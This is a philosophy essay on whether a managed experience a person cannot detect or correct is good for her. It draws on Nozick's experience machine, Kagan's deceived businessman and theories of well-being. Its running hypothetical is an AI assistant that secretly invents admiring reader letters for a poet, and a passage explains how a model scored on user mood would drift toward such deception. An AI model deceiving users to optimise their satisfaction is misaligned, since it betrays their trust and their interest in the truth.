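# Can a managed experience be good for a person who cannot detect or correct it?

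## The question and the distinctions it needs

A managed experience is one that someone or something else arranges to feel satisfying, whether or not it matches the facts. Relatives manage an old man's experience when they hide bad news from him, friends do it when they praise a bad novel, and software can now do it all day. Sometimes the person can neither find out nor stop it. Whether the experience can still be good for her is a question in the philosophy of well-being, the branch of ethics that studies what makes a life go well for the person living it. It is also a practical question for people who care for patients with dementia and people who build companion software.

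Much of the difficulty comes from running several questions together. One simple case is enough to pull them apart. The case is an invention.

### Ruth and her readers

Ruth is retired and writes poems that she would like people to read. She gives each one to an assistant, a computer program that handles her correspondence, and asks it to find readers. The assistant tells her that it has found some, but it invents them and writes their letters itself. In these letters, a schoolteacher in Leeds has pinned one of the poems above her desk, and a widower tells Ruth that another got him through February. Nobody except Ruth has ever read the poems. She believes the letters are real, and she answers them, looks forward to the post and writes more.

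Ruth is right that she writes the poems and chooses the words herself, but she is wrong about what happens to the poems after they leave her desk.

A person in a managed experience may be able to detect it, correct it, both, or neither. Detecting it means finding out that it is managed or that it misrepresents the facts. Correcting it means changing it, leaving it, or getting its errors fixed.

| | Ruth can correct it | Ruth cannot correct it |
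|---|---|---|
| Ruth can detect it | The teacher and the widower make the same odd spelling mistake. Ruth can cancel the assistant and post her poems to a magazine. | Ruth notices the mistake, but she cannot leave the house, and her son, who controls the account, refuses to change anything. |
| Ruth cannot detect it | The letters are flawless. One setting would stop all invented post, and Ruth is free to change it any day. | The letters are flawless, and only her son can change the settings. |

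Detecting depends on evidence and on the ability to use it, while correcting depends on power. Take away Ruth's power to cancel the assistant while she suspects nothing, and not an hour of her life feels any different. Give her the knowledge without the power, and the satisfaction probably goes: she now has a drawer of letters that she knows to be fake, with more on the way. (She might go on enjoying them as one enjoys a novel, but that would be a different enjoyment.)

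The power to end an arrangement is of little use to someone who doesn't know the truth about it. In the lower left box, Ruth could end the arrangement this afternoon, but she has no reason to. Her power still matters, because a niece who knew the truth could tell her in one sentence, and Ruth could then act on it. In the lower right box, telling Ruth would only move her to the unhappy box above, where she knows the truth but can't end the arrangement. So telling people the truth and giving them a way out are separate remedies, and either can fail without the other.

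### Where the incapacity comes from

The illusion may be perfect, meaning that the letters contain no slips and no one in Ruth's place, not even a detective, could run a check that would expose it. Her own abilities hardly matter in that case.

Or Ruth may have lost mental capacity, for example through advanced dementia. The letters could be so clumsy, with the assistant's name at the foot of every page, that a visitor would see through them in a minute. Ruth still could not understand what she saw, or could not remember it until the afternoon. Her impairment, rather than the quality of the illusion, prevents her from detecting it, and usually prevents her from correcting it too.

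A person of sound mind may also be unable to detect even an imperfect illusion if all her information about it comes from one source. Everything Ruth knows about her readers reaches her through the assistant. If she asks whether the widower exists, it produces a photograph. If she wants a second opinion, it writes one. More evidence doesn't help her if it all comes from the source she has begun to doubt, but one independent source, such as a neighbour willing to telephone Leeds, might settle the matter in a morning. The assistant also carries out her instructions, so the same dependence can prevent her from correcting the illusion.

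### What "good for Ruth" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* opens by defining well-being as what is non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person. Being good for someone is different from simply being good. In the entry's example, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting.

Being good for someone also differs from being morally good. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood gives the example of Korva, a student who loves meat but can get it only from factory farms. He stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against eating it. If Korva keeps eating meat, she lives contentedly and seldom thinks about the issue. If she stops, she enjoys her meals less, drifts away from her friends and family, and becomes somewhat less healthy. Eating meat is therefore better for Korva, even though giving it up is morally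 better. Similarly, the assistant may wrong Ruth by lying to her and still do her good, or it may be completely honest and leave her worse off. Heathwood also distinguishes well-being from excellence. Ruth's poems might be superb, but that alone would not show how well her life is going.

Something is intrinsically good for a person if it is good for her in itself, and instrumentally good if it is good because of its effects. Heathwood, who uses the terms "basic" and "derivative", suggests telling them apart by imagining that the person gets the thing without its usual effects and asking whether it still seems to benefit her. Winning the lottery doesn't seem to benefit her if she immediately loses the money in a bad investment, which suggests that the win is only instrumentally good.

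A stricter form of the test uses two cases that differ in only one respect. Giles lies in a coma for two days and then dies. In one version the rest of his body is in perfect health; in the other he has a slightly bruised kidney. Heathwood is confident that the healthier Giles is no better off, and concludes that health has no intrinsic value for a person. He then imagines that Giles wakes for a few moments, sees his family and feels happy. Heathwood is less sure here, but is inclined to say that the moment was good for Giles. The test relies on the intuitions of whoever applies it, so its results are no more certain than those intuitions.

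Ruth's letters could easily be good for her instrumentally. Perhaps they get her out of bed and keep her writing, and an experiment could measure such effects. It could not measure whether her satisfaction is good for her in itself, or whether having readers is. To examine that, we can compare her with a counterpart like the second Giles, a Ruth with real readers. This Ruth writes the same poems and gets the same letters, word for word, on the same mornings, but an actual schoolteacher and an actual widower wrote them. Everything she feels and does afterwards is the same. If Ruth with real readers is better off, the readers themselves must account for the difference.

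### Some benefit, equal benefit, net benefit

"Are the invented letters good for Ruth?" can mean at least three things.

- Some benefit: do the letters add anything to her well-being, however little?
- Equal benefit: are they as good for her as the same letters from real readers would be?
- Net benefit: do they leave her better off than the best alternative open to her?

If real readers are worth having, and the invented letters therefore benefit Ruth less than real ones would, the invented letters may still be worth something to her. They may even bring a net benefit. If real readers are unavailable and the only alternative is an empty letterbox, the invented letters may be the best she can get.

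Now suppose the letters have no net benefit, because they keep Ruth at home when she would flourish in a poetry group at the library, ten minutes' walk away. The question of equal benefit would still be open, since letters from real readers might also have kept her at home, and the group might have been better for her than those letters too.

Even if a managed experience provides no benefit, the other two questions remain open, though the cases are odder. If having readers did nothing for Ruth, the invented letters and the real ones would be equally good for her, because neither would benefit her. An experience with no benefit can also be the best available. Suppose that if the assistant stops inventing readers, it will forward the opinions of some real ones, and that these are cruel. The invented letters add nothing, yet Ruth is better off with them than with anything else she can have.

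The three questions require different comparisons. We test for some benefit by comparing Ruth's life with the same life without the letters, and for equal benefit by comparing the letters with what they imitate. Net benefit depends on the available alternatives, which can change from one week to the next.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known managed experience in philosophy is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a passage called *The Experience Machine*, Nozick asks readers to suppose that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel that she was writing a great novel, making a friend, or reading an interesting book, while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She chooses her programme from a large library, which businesses have compiled by researching the lives of many other people,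 so she need not worry about overlooking something desirable. Inside the tank, she does not know that she is there and thinks everything is really happening. Nozick adds that other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside for their sake, and he asks readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines.

In 1974, Nozick asked whether to "plug into this machine for life". The user selects her experiences for, say, the next two years, then has ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank to select those for the two years after that. Summaries sometimes mistake this two-year block for the whole stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, for example, describes the 1974 version as plugging in for two years and only the later version as plugging in for life.

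That later version appeared in Nozick's 1989 book *The Examined Life*. The experiences now include writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, and loving someone who loves you back. The user can programme tomorrow, this year, or the rest of her life, and Nozick again asks about the rest of her life. The providers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. Once inside, the user forgets that she entered, so the knowledge can't spoil her pleasure. If she wants uncertainty, a random device can choose among alternatives that she selected beforehand. Nozick insists that he is asking about value, which is a different question from whether anyone can know that she is not already in such a machine, or whether the experiences in it make up a real world of their own.

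Nozick's two versions differ in what the user can detect and correct. In the 1974 version, she leaves the tank every two years, if only for ten minutes. While she is out, she knows what has been going on and could presumably refuse to go back in, although Nozick mentions the break only as time to choose her next experiences. In the 1989 version, he describes no break and no exit, so a user who has programmed the rest of her life can never detect or correct the arrangement.

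Ruth's situation is milder than that of the machine's user because she is deceived about her readers and little else, while nearly everything in the tank is false. It is harsher because, unlike the user, she did not knowingly choose her illusion. She is closer to a companion case that Nozick gives in 1989, of children whose great satisfactions all rest on deceptions they will never detect, including critics and friends who only pretend to admire their art. He thinks few of us would wish such a life on our children. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins 2016) collects several more of these everyday cases, in which a person is happy but doesn't know one or more key facts about her life.

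Nozick thinks that we would not plug in, and infers that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have disputed this inference ever since. "Would you plug in?" leaves open which of the three questions of benefit is meant, and Nozick's remarks touch on all of them. He allows that the machine might give pleasures that would be acceptable "in limited doses", which grants it some benefit. He sets aside the comparison with a life of torture, where the machine might well bring a net benefit. He asks instead whether life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best.

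Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, makes much the same distinction from the opposing side. He argues that there is no general answer to whether a person should plug in, because it depends on her circumstances. Someone in unending torment would gain by it. Someone who wants to see what lives on an unexplored stretch of the ocean floor would have to go down and look, since no one yet knows what the machine should show her. Kraut thinks the issue worth debating is equal benefit, meaning whether a life in contact with reality is better than one that feels exactly the same but lacks that contact.

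### Experience and agency

Experientialism is the view that only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. Hawkins uses the word for any such theory, including hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Kraut uses it more narrowly, for a view on which many kinds of experience are good and pleasure is only one of them. The wider use suits Ruth's case better because Kraut and the hedonist agree that, if the letters feel the same, it makes no difference in itself who wrote them. Crisp writes in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* that, for the hedonist, a life on the machine is "no worse" for the person than an equally pleasant life in the real world.

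The experience requirement is the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experience. It differs from experientialism, though the two are easily confused. Someone could accept the requirement, as worded here, and reject experientialism by holding that an admiring letter does not benefit Ruth before it reaches her, but that once she has read and enjoyed it, it benefits her more if the admirer exists.

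A person has actual agency when her own choices and efforts bring about what she takes herself to be doing. Ruth has it when she writes poems, but not when she tries to comfort a widower, because he does not exist. Nozick suspects that a person on the experience machine would make no choices at all, and he counts "actually (and freely) choosing" among the things we want to be real. In 1974 he also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. This roughly reverses Ruth's case, since her poems could have real readers without her having done the work.

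People can still have actual agency in artificial surroundings. Crisp describes a more sophisticated machine whose users share a virtual world and make their own decisions in it. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro there takes the same planning and skill as climbing the mountain in Tanzania.

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who acts and who controls the result. A person can have it without actual agency. Ruth has this feeling about writing her poems and about reaching strangers with them, but it is accurate only about the writing.

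A comfort-optimised AI is one that its developers train or tune to make the user feel satisfied, as judged by ratings, engagement or reported mood. Ruth's assistant could be one even if nobody told it to deceive her. If it is scored on her mood, an invented letter earns the same score as a real one and is much easier to supply. An assistant scored on whether anyone had read the poems would not be comfort-optimised, even if Ruth could never tell the two assistants apart.

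## Arguments from imagined lives

Nozick described a tank and asked a question, and he left most of the argument for others to write down. Hawkins puts it in three lines, roughly these:

1. If some form of experientialism is true, most people who hear about the machine will want to plug in.
2. Most people who hear about it do not want to.
3. Therefore no form of experientialism is true.

The argument is valid, so an experientialist has to reject one of its premises. The claim about what most people want is factual, and Hawkins complains that philosophers treat it as common knowledge based on classroom anecdotes, which are mixed. Surveys have found majorities against plugging in, though the size of the majority may depend on how the question is worded.

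The conditional premise is harder to defend. Hawkins grants that it is partly true. If only experiences count, and the machine works as described, plugging in is the best thing a person can do for herself. A real life could at most be as good, and would be far less dependable. But experientialism could be true without most people believing it, just as smoking harmed people before most of them thought so. And someone who did believe it might still refuse to plug in, because people want things besides their own good.

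Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, finds a similar gap in Nozick's argument, which uses "matters" in two senses. Nozick observes that we care about more than how our lives feel, infers that how a life feels is not all that matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. A woman who says it matters to her whether it rains today means only that she has hopes about the weather, but if she says that philosophy is all that matters in life, she may be telling us what makes a life good. Nozick's first inference requires the weaker sense, in which things matter because we care about them, while his conclusion requires the stronger sense, in which they matter because they make a life good.

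To close the gap, Nozick's defenders need a link between what people want and what is good for them. Silverstein considers three and gives a counterexample to each. The first is that getting what we want is what's good for us, but people often get the thing they most wanted and are no better off. The second is that what nearly everyone wants is a sure sign of what is good, but nearly everyone wants wealth, and some people live well without it. The third counts only what nearly everyone wants for its own sake, which excludes wealth because wealth is only a means. Here Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies lace their cigarettes until most of the world craves smoking for its own sake, gets no enjoyment from it, and turns down a cure. The third proposal would imply that smoking is good for these people.

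The cigarettes show that our wants can mislead us. They don't show that our wants are no evidence at all, and the machine argument can be rebuilt to claim only evidence. The philosophers Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten have set it out as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for an observation better than its rivals do. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a thesis that defends hedonism, takes this to be the version worth answering. Slightly shortened, it runs:

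1. Judged by how it feels, life on the machine would be much better than real life. (Nozick stipulates this.)
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, most reasonable people prefer real life.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
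5. Experientialists deny that there is any such good, so it is reasonable to believe that they are wrong.

Weijers and Schouten also give a deductive version, which replaces step 4 with the rule that whatever matters for its own sake to most reasonable people is good for people in itself. Fred Feldman and Sharon Hewitt both reject this rule, and the laced cigarettes are a counterexample to it, at least if the smokers count as reasonable. The cigarettes are not a counterexample to the explanatory version, because we know that the additive better explains the craving. An opponent of that version has to give a better explanation of why people refuse the machine, one that doesn't suppose that reality is good for us.

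### Other explanations of the refusal

People may refuse the machine because they don't trust it. The power could fail, or the operators could turn out to be sadists. Silverstein gives this worry little weight, although he is defending hedonism. He suggests that most of us would still refuse even if we could try the machine first and it mixed in enough misery to keep the pleasures from becoming dull. Hawkins takes the worry more seriously, because nobody could ever know that a real machine would not malfunction, and stipulating that it works may not remove the doubt. People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have.

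Curiosity is harder to set aside as a reason for refusing the machine. Many people want to know how things really are, whether or not the knowledge does them any good. Hawkins says she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. A promise that they would be all right wouldn't comfort her much, since part of loving someone is wanting to follow how that person's life unfolds. Hawkins is not an experientialist, and she suspects that such knowledge usually is good for her. But she admits she would want it either way, so her refusal doesn't settle whether it is good for her.

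Hawkins thinks that counting only the refusals people make for the sake of their own good leads to a dilemma. To sort self-interested desires from the rest, we would already need to know what a person's good consists in, which is the point in dispute. If we don't sort them, we can't tell whether a refusal is about the person's own good.

Moral concern may also affect how people judge plugging in. Someone who plugs in abandons her friends, her debts and anyone she might have helped. Nozick anticipated this and stipulated that everybody else can plug in too, which Silverstein accepts as an answer. But Silverstein points to other kinds of value that no stipulation removes. A life in a tank is unattractive to look at, and it leaves undeveloped much of what people take to be central to human nature. A person could be repelled by such a life for both reasons even if the one in the tank is doing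 very well. James Griffin says he wants contact with reality because it would make *his* life better for him, and not because it would be nobler or more beautiful. Silverstein objects that Griffin asserts this without an argument. That is true, but everyone in this debate relies on similar reports about what seems good for a person, and Griffin at least addresses the right question, which is whether a life is good for the person living it.

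In his most ambitious explanation of the desire for reality, Silverstein draws on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton to suggest that experiences of happiness shape our desires. We repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so we come to want the truth, at first for the sake of happiness and eventually for itself. People who pursue happiness directly also tend not to find it, so we learn to pursue other things. On this account, the machine is an exception, because in it deception brings no suffering and pursuing happiness directly works, so our learned aversion is misplaced. Silverstein also argues that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the most likely reason is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

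The misfiring is believable, since we should expect a habit formed by ordinary lies to be unreliable about a perfect one. The further conclusion is much weaker, because the origin of a desire doesn't determine the value of its object. Natural selection presumably gave us a taste for pleasure because it steered our ancestors towards food and mates, but hardly anyone concludes that having descendants is the only thing good for us. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, offers a similar story in which hunter-gatherers rewarded achievement with food and esteem. He concedes that there is an evolutionary story about pleasure too, but thinks it does less damage to the case for pleasure, because all human beings have sought pleasure, while the prizing of individual achievement varies between cultures. Wide agreement about pleasure gives us a reason to think it good, which Nozick never denied,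 but not much reason to think that nothing else is.

Buscicchi, who sides with Silverstein on hedonism, also doubts that pleasure-seeking could fully explain why people refuse the machine. That would require pleasure to be our only motive, and the refusal seems to be evidence that it isn't. He allows that pleasure-seeking may be part of the explanation. Hewitt's more cautious point, as Buscicchi reports it, is that our reactions to the machine arise before we reflect on them, their sources are hidden from us, and we shouldn't infer values from them without careful testing.

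### Two lives that feel the same

Most of these rival explanations arise because Nozick asks the reader to choose. When she decides, she knows that the experiences offered are unreal, and her fears, attachments and curiosity can influence her decision.

His 1989 case of the child whose admirers are only pretending avoids some of this, because it asks what a parent would wish for someone else. The parent isn't going into a tank, there is no technology to distrust, and a loving parent mostly wants what is good for the child. But parents also want their children to deserve the praise they get and not to be laughed at, and they could want this even if the laughter did the child no harm.

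Crisp drops the choice because he thinks it raises needless technical and empirical questions. He describes a woman, P, who writes a great novel, is brave, kind and witty, makes scientific discoveries, runs her own life and enjoys all of it. Another woman, Q, has been on an experience machine since birth, and the machine replays P's experiences to her exactly. A hedonist has to say that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp, who is defending hedonism, admits that most of us will recoil from that.

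Hawkins retells the comparison with twins. Molly lives a splendid real life to the age of a hundred. The neuropsychologists take Polly away at birth and give her the same experiences, moment for moment, and she dies content at the same age. Hawkins asks whether one life was better for the twin who lived it or the two were equally good. Both lives are over, so readers don't have to worry about whether the machine will work. Neither twin chose her life, and readers aren't asked to give up their own. Both lives also feel enviable, so no one will confuse the question with whether the machine is better than poverty or torture. Eden Lin has used the same kind of comparison to argue against experientialism.

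Hawkins says that the comparison leaves no room for desires unrelated to welfare. She seems to be right about desires concerning one's own future, but readers can still confuse welfare with the other standards by which we judge lives. A reader who thinks Polly's life a sad waste may be judging it as an onlooker rather than asking how it went for Polly.

Crisp offers a counter-case in which R's life resembles P's as far as possible, with the novel, the virtues and the discoveries, but without any enjoyment or suffering. Perhaps she works from a sense of duty. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for R, and he hopes this will make us doubt whether achievement added anything to P's. That conclusion doesn't follow without further argument. Real achievement might be good for a person only if she enjoys it, and still be part of what makes P better off than Q. Crisp's answer to a proposal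 of this sort is to ask why, if appreciating something can contribute alongside enjoyment, it can't contribute alone. But many things contribute only in combination with others, as petrol helps move a car only when there is a spark.

### The deceived businessman

The best-known version without a machine comes from Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998). Weijers (2017) summarises it in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* Two successful businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving firm and the respect of the community. One was right. The other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which will soon be bankrupt. Their experiences were the same. Most people prefer the life of the man who was right, and many philosophers conclude that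 something besides experience matters.

One of Weijers's two complaints about how Kagan built the case is that the story isn't believable. So much deception could hardly go unnoticed for a lifetime, and a wife who is pretending will hug less tenderly, so the deceived man's days would be a little worse. We are supposed to ignore this, but Weijers doubts that we do when we judge the case intuitively, because every deception we have learned from was uncovered, usually with bad results. The obvious reply is to choose a smaller lie, or to return to the twins, since a machine can copy a hug exactly. But the twins make the scenario remote again, which was the trouble with the tank.

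His other complaint, the "freebie" problem, applies to the twins as well. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so the honest life adds contact with reality with no loss of pleasure. A sensible hedonist is not certain of hedonism. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that contact with reality is good for people, and that it would then be worth *v*. She gains *p* × *v* on average by choosing the honest life, and gives up nothing. That is more than zero even if *p* is one in a thousand, so she should choose the honest life while remaining a hedonist. According to Weijers, Lin reads such a preference as a sign that the extra has some value, but Weijers thinks it shows only that the chooser isn't dogmatic.

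The same kind of argument can be made against a theory on which only truth, beauty, friendship and the appreciation of them are good for us. A supporter of this theory who was offered two lives equally rich in all of these, one very happy and the other sad throughout, should choose the happy one. If a preference of that kind refuted a theory, it would refute hers too.

A hedonist with slight doubts about hedonism could choose Molly's life over her twin's because of those doubts alone, even if she thinks the two lives are probably equal in value. So the question "Which life would you choose?" can't show that people think Molly's life was better. Hawkins asks instead whether the twins' lives are equal in value, and the doubtful hedonist can answer that they probably are. Someone who firmly answers that Molly's life was better is expressing more than slight doubt about hedonism. The comparison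 should therefore allow "equal" as an answer and ask people how confident they are. If people are forced to pick one life, picking Molly's is little evidence that they think it was better.

Weijers prefers to measure how much people value honesty by adding happiness to the deceived life. Suppose the hedonist is 95 per cent sure of her view and gives the other 5 per cent to a theory on which pleasure counts just as much but deception makes a life worse by ten units. The expected loss from deception is then half a unit, so she should accept the deceived life if it offers one extra unit of pleasure. People who refuse that offer either have much less confidence in hedonism or value honesty more. But adding happiness reintroduces a trade-off like the one in Nozick's question, which makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who accepts the extra unit may still believe that deception is bad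 for a person, but not bad enough to outweigh the added pleasure.

Weijers's replacement has such a trade-off. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists, and Jenny delights in discussing the case against religion with him. Fred secretly converts. He keeps up the conversations for her sake, hides his new faith completely, and becomes a more attentive husband because his religion honours marriage. Jenny never suspects his conversion, and they die together in a balloon accident. In another version, Fred takes up an online game instead of converting. Jenny is not deceived, but she is less happy and the marriage is more ordinary. Which Jenny had the better life?

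The deceived Jenny seems to have the better life, which is a problem for anyone who thought the businessman's case had settled the question. But this gives hedonism little support, because she also has a better marriage and a husband who does more for her, and critics of hedonism typically count these among the goods that are not just experiences. Fred's lie is also kind, whereas the businessman's family was callous. Weijers considers a smaller change to the original story, in which the businessman is happier because his wife's affair leaves him more time to himself. He finds that version faulty too, since readers may look down on the man as a dupe.

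### Must a benefit change the person?

Kagan also supplied what may be the best argument for setting aside the businessman example. In *The limits of well-being* (Kagan, 1992), he argues that whatever benefits a person must make a difference to *her*. Since a person is only a body and a mind, a benefit must involve some difference in one or the other. The two businessmen had the same experiences, and we can suppose that their bodies matched as well. The affair and the theft were facts about other people, so the deceived man was no worse off than the other.

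This view is close to experientialism, but it allows that an unfelt difference in the body might count. It does rule out the readers in Leeds as a source of benefit. If Ruth and her luckier counterpart are alike in body and mind, the schoolteacher's existence can't make either of them better off.

Kagan leaves room for the intuition that something went badly wrong in the deceived businessman's case. A person's life plausibly includes more than facts about her body and mind, so whether her life goes well may be a separate question from whether she is well off. If so, the deception could have made the businessman's life worse without reducing his well-being.

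The weak point is the premise that a benefit must make a difference within the person. A woman can become an aunt while she is asleep, when a child is born on another continent. This changes what is true of her without changing her body or mind. Experientialists and their critics disagree about whether such a change can ever be good for her, so the critics have no reason to grant the premise.

A less blunt reply can draw on Hawkins. Knowledge is a relation between a mind and the world. Molly knows a great deal about her life, while Polly, whose mind feels the same from within, is wrong about nearly everything. If knowing certain facts is what benefits a person, the benefit depends partly on her own mind, unlike a stranger's secret admiration. Hawkins describes, without defending, a view on which states of affairs are good for a person only if she knows about them. This view keeps part of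 what makes Kagan's premise attractive, because nothing can benefit a person without her knowledge. But it doesn't satisfy the premise as he means it, because the difference between knowing and merely being convinced still lies partly outside the person.

### What is missing in the tank

Polly is in a tank, there is nobody else in her world, and almost everything she believes about it is false. These features can occur separately, but her case combines them, so it is hard to say which of them makes her life worse.

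Being in a tank matters little by itself. If several people share a machine, know where they are, and become friends, much of the horror disappears. Their friendships are real even though the mountains they see are artificial. Being alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the horror either. A woman might spend a happy year solving chess problems in a simulated cottage, knowing that nobody else is in the simulation. She may be missing something, but her solutions are correct and nobody is fooling her.

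In another version, the machine interferes with the chess. Whenever she overlooks a defence, it hides the oversight from her, and it makes her feel triumphant about solutions that fail even on the simulated board. She is now wrong about the simulated world as well as the real one, and wrong about what she cares about in it. This year seems worse than the one without the interference, although both feel the same to her.

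The businessman points the same way. He had real people around him all his life and was wrong about them. So what seems to do the work is error, and error about things that are important to the person. (Hawkins sees little value in knowing how many ants live in her backyard.)

A person who is wrong in this way usually suffers a second loss, because the facts are also not as she wants them to be. Hawkins separates the two losses with four lives, which can be applied to Ruth. She may have readers and know it, have readers and never hear of them, have none and know it, or have none and never find out. If only the facts count, the two Ruths with readers are equally well off, and better off than the two without. If only knowledge counts, the two who know the truth are better off, even though one of them knows that nobody reads her. On the knowledge view, telling the deceived Ruth the truth gives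 her something good, however much pleasure she loses. On the facts view, it gives her nothing good in itself, since she has no readers either way. A theory can also count both facts and knowledge, and the verdict that Molly did better than Polly fits all of these views.

### How far the cases reach

If the verdict is right and Molly's life was better, then a managed experience is not as good for a person as the real thing, and the claim of equal benefit is false. That would not settle whether Polly's hundred happy years were good for her. Hawkins points out that rejecting experientialism means denying that the machine life ranks best, which doesn't require ranking it near the bottom. Many critics of hedonism count happiness as a significant good in its own right.

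To test whether illusory enjoyment has some benefit, we would need a different comparison, which Crisp's cases nearly supply. He has P, who enjoys a real life, Q, who enjoys a copy of it, and R, who has the real life without the enjoyment. The missing case is a woman on the machine who is as deluded as Q but enjoys none of it. If Q is better off than she is, illusory enjoyment is worth something. Most people would probably say Q is better off, but Q gets the enjoyment without giving anything up, so a forced choice between the two lives would prove as little here as it did for the businessman. One could also hold that being deceived is bad enough to cancel the enjoyment. The cases can't settle this, because they show at most that deception makes a life worse, and Nozick never worked out by how much.

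Whether a managed experience is a net benefit depends on the alternatives, which most of the cases leave out. Hawkins's students often say that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan with little hope of anything better, and she points out that someone who rejects experientialism can agree. Two of Weijers's cases compare a deceived life with a less happy honest one. Weijers himself distrusts the case of the altered businessman, but in Jenny's case the deceived life is arguably better. Nozick never tells the parent in his example what the child would have instead. The parent should obviously prefer that the child feel the same pride and have sincere critics, but even a loving parent might hesitate to choose a lifetime of work that nobody admires, even in pretence.

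## What theories of well-being imply about undetected illusion

We can compare two whole lives and see that one went better without knowing why. A reader may be sure that Molly was better off than Polly and still not know what to think about a smaller illusion like Ruth's. A theory of well-being is a claim about which things are good in themselves for a person, and we can use such a claim to judge Ruth's case.

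In the version of the case that matters here, Ruth can neither detect nor correct the illusion, because the letters are flawless and only her son can change the settings. Learning the truth would break her heart. Suppose the letters give her ten units of pleasure a week. Nobody can measure pleasure this way, but figures make the comparisons easier to follow. If her son stopped the letters, she might get no post and be miserable. Or he might take her to the library's poetry group, where half a dozen people would listen to her poems and argue with her about them, and she would get six units of pleasure.

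### Theories that count only experience

Hedonism is the easiest theory to apply. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two accounts of pleasure among the classical utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham took it to be a sensation with an indefinable pleasant tone. Henry Sidgwick could find no tone common to all pleasures, so he defined pleasure as a feeling that a person finds desirable while she has it. On either account, Ruth can tell by introspection how much pleasure she is getting, so it makes no difference who wrote the letters. They are worth ten units to her, as real ones would be, and are better for her than either the empty letterbox or the poetry group. A hedonist who wants her to go to the library has to argue from the consequences, for instance that lies tend to be discovered.

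Kraut agrees that everything good for a person lies within her experience, but he thinks pleasure is only one part of that good. He points out that we would be deeply disappointed if someone gave us the pleasure of hearing a new orchestra without the sound. The experiences he values include feeling loved and having a sense of accomplishment, and the letters give Ruth both. On his theory, then, they benefit her as much as real ones would. Kraut sets aside the problem of false friends in his lectures, so this conclusion applies his theory to a case he does not discuss.

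Kraut's argument about illusion uses the example of a man on the experience machine who falsely believes he is in a small hall, listening to a violinist play Bach's solo sonatas. Kraut thinks the man's mistake about the source of the music leaves him no worse off. This is plausible because the man enjoys the sound and could go on enjoying it if he learned the truth. It is less plausible for Ruth, who enjoys having readers and would have little left to enjoy if she learned the truth.

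Kraut's theory could still favor the library for Ruth. He denies that a person is "sovereign" about her own good. He imagines a small child who chooses to spend years on the machine tasting chocolate cake. He thinks she is living badly, though fully satisfied, because her experience is so narrow, and it would be just as narrow if the cake were real. Unbroken praise may be narrow too. The poetry group would bring embarrassment, curiosity and the relief of fixing a bad line, and Kraut holds that unpleasant states can enrich a life when they form part of a larger whole. On his theory, a week with six units of pleasure at the library might be better for Ruth than a week with ten at home.

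Kraut also offers a possible fallback position, on which some goods lie outside experience but no amount of them is worth as much as enough good experience. Real readers would then make Ruth better off, but the difference would hardly matter in practice. He does not argue for the weights this position assumes.

### Getting what one wants

According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. A desire is satisfied when the thing she wants happens, not when she feels satisfied. If Ruth wants strangers to read her poems, her desire is satisfied when they do, even if she never finds out.

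The letters don't satisfy that desire at all. They do give her some smaller things that she wants, such as something interesting to open at breakfast and a reason to write back, so they benefit her somewhat, but far less than real letters would. If she wants to be heard more than she wants to be entertained, the poetry group is better for her. The comparison with an empty letterbox is closer, because she has no readers either way. The letters give her pleasant mornings, which she wants, but she is also being fooled, which she presumably doesn't want.

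The desire theory has odder consequences when someone gets what she wants without knowing it. Suppose one of Ruth's drafts blows out of her window, and a postman picks it up, loves it and keeps it in his wallet for years. She never hears about him. A desire theorist has to say that he makes her life better. Sumner thinks such cases refute the theory. Most of us have wishes about distant places and times, and he finds it hard to believe that we become better off, unawares, whenever one happens to come true. If one comes true after we die, either the person who benefits is already dead or the benefit works backwards in time.

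### Events and knowledge

In *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, Hawkins (2015) argues that philosophers have conflated two claims. The first, which desire theories hold, is that certain events make a person's life better or worse whether or not she knows about them. The second is that it is good for her to know the significant facts of her own life.

Hawkins's four versions of Ruth's life separate the two claims. In each, Ruth either has readers or has none, and either knows which is true or doesn't. The table lists these lives, assumed to be otherwise identical, in the order of Hawkins's paper. The final column shows what follows from Hawkins's conditional claim that events matter to a person's well-being only if that person knows about them.

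| Case | If events matter | If knowledge matters | If events matter only when known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth has readers and knows it | Better | Better | Good for her |
| 2. Ruth has no readers and knows it | Worse | Better | Bad for her |
| 3. Ruth has no readers and doesn't know it | Worse | Worse | No effect |
| 4. Ruth has readers and doesn't know it | Better | Worse | No effect |

In a later passage, Hawkins writes that a desire theory ranks case 3 above case 4, but this is a slip, since the person gets what she wants in case 4 but not in case 3. In ranking the cases by events, Hawkins assumes that the person has no desire to know how things stand. If Ruth wants to know, a desire theorist will count her knowledge as one more thing she wants and gets.

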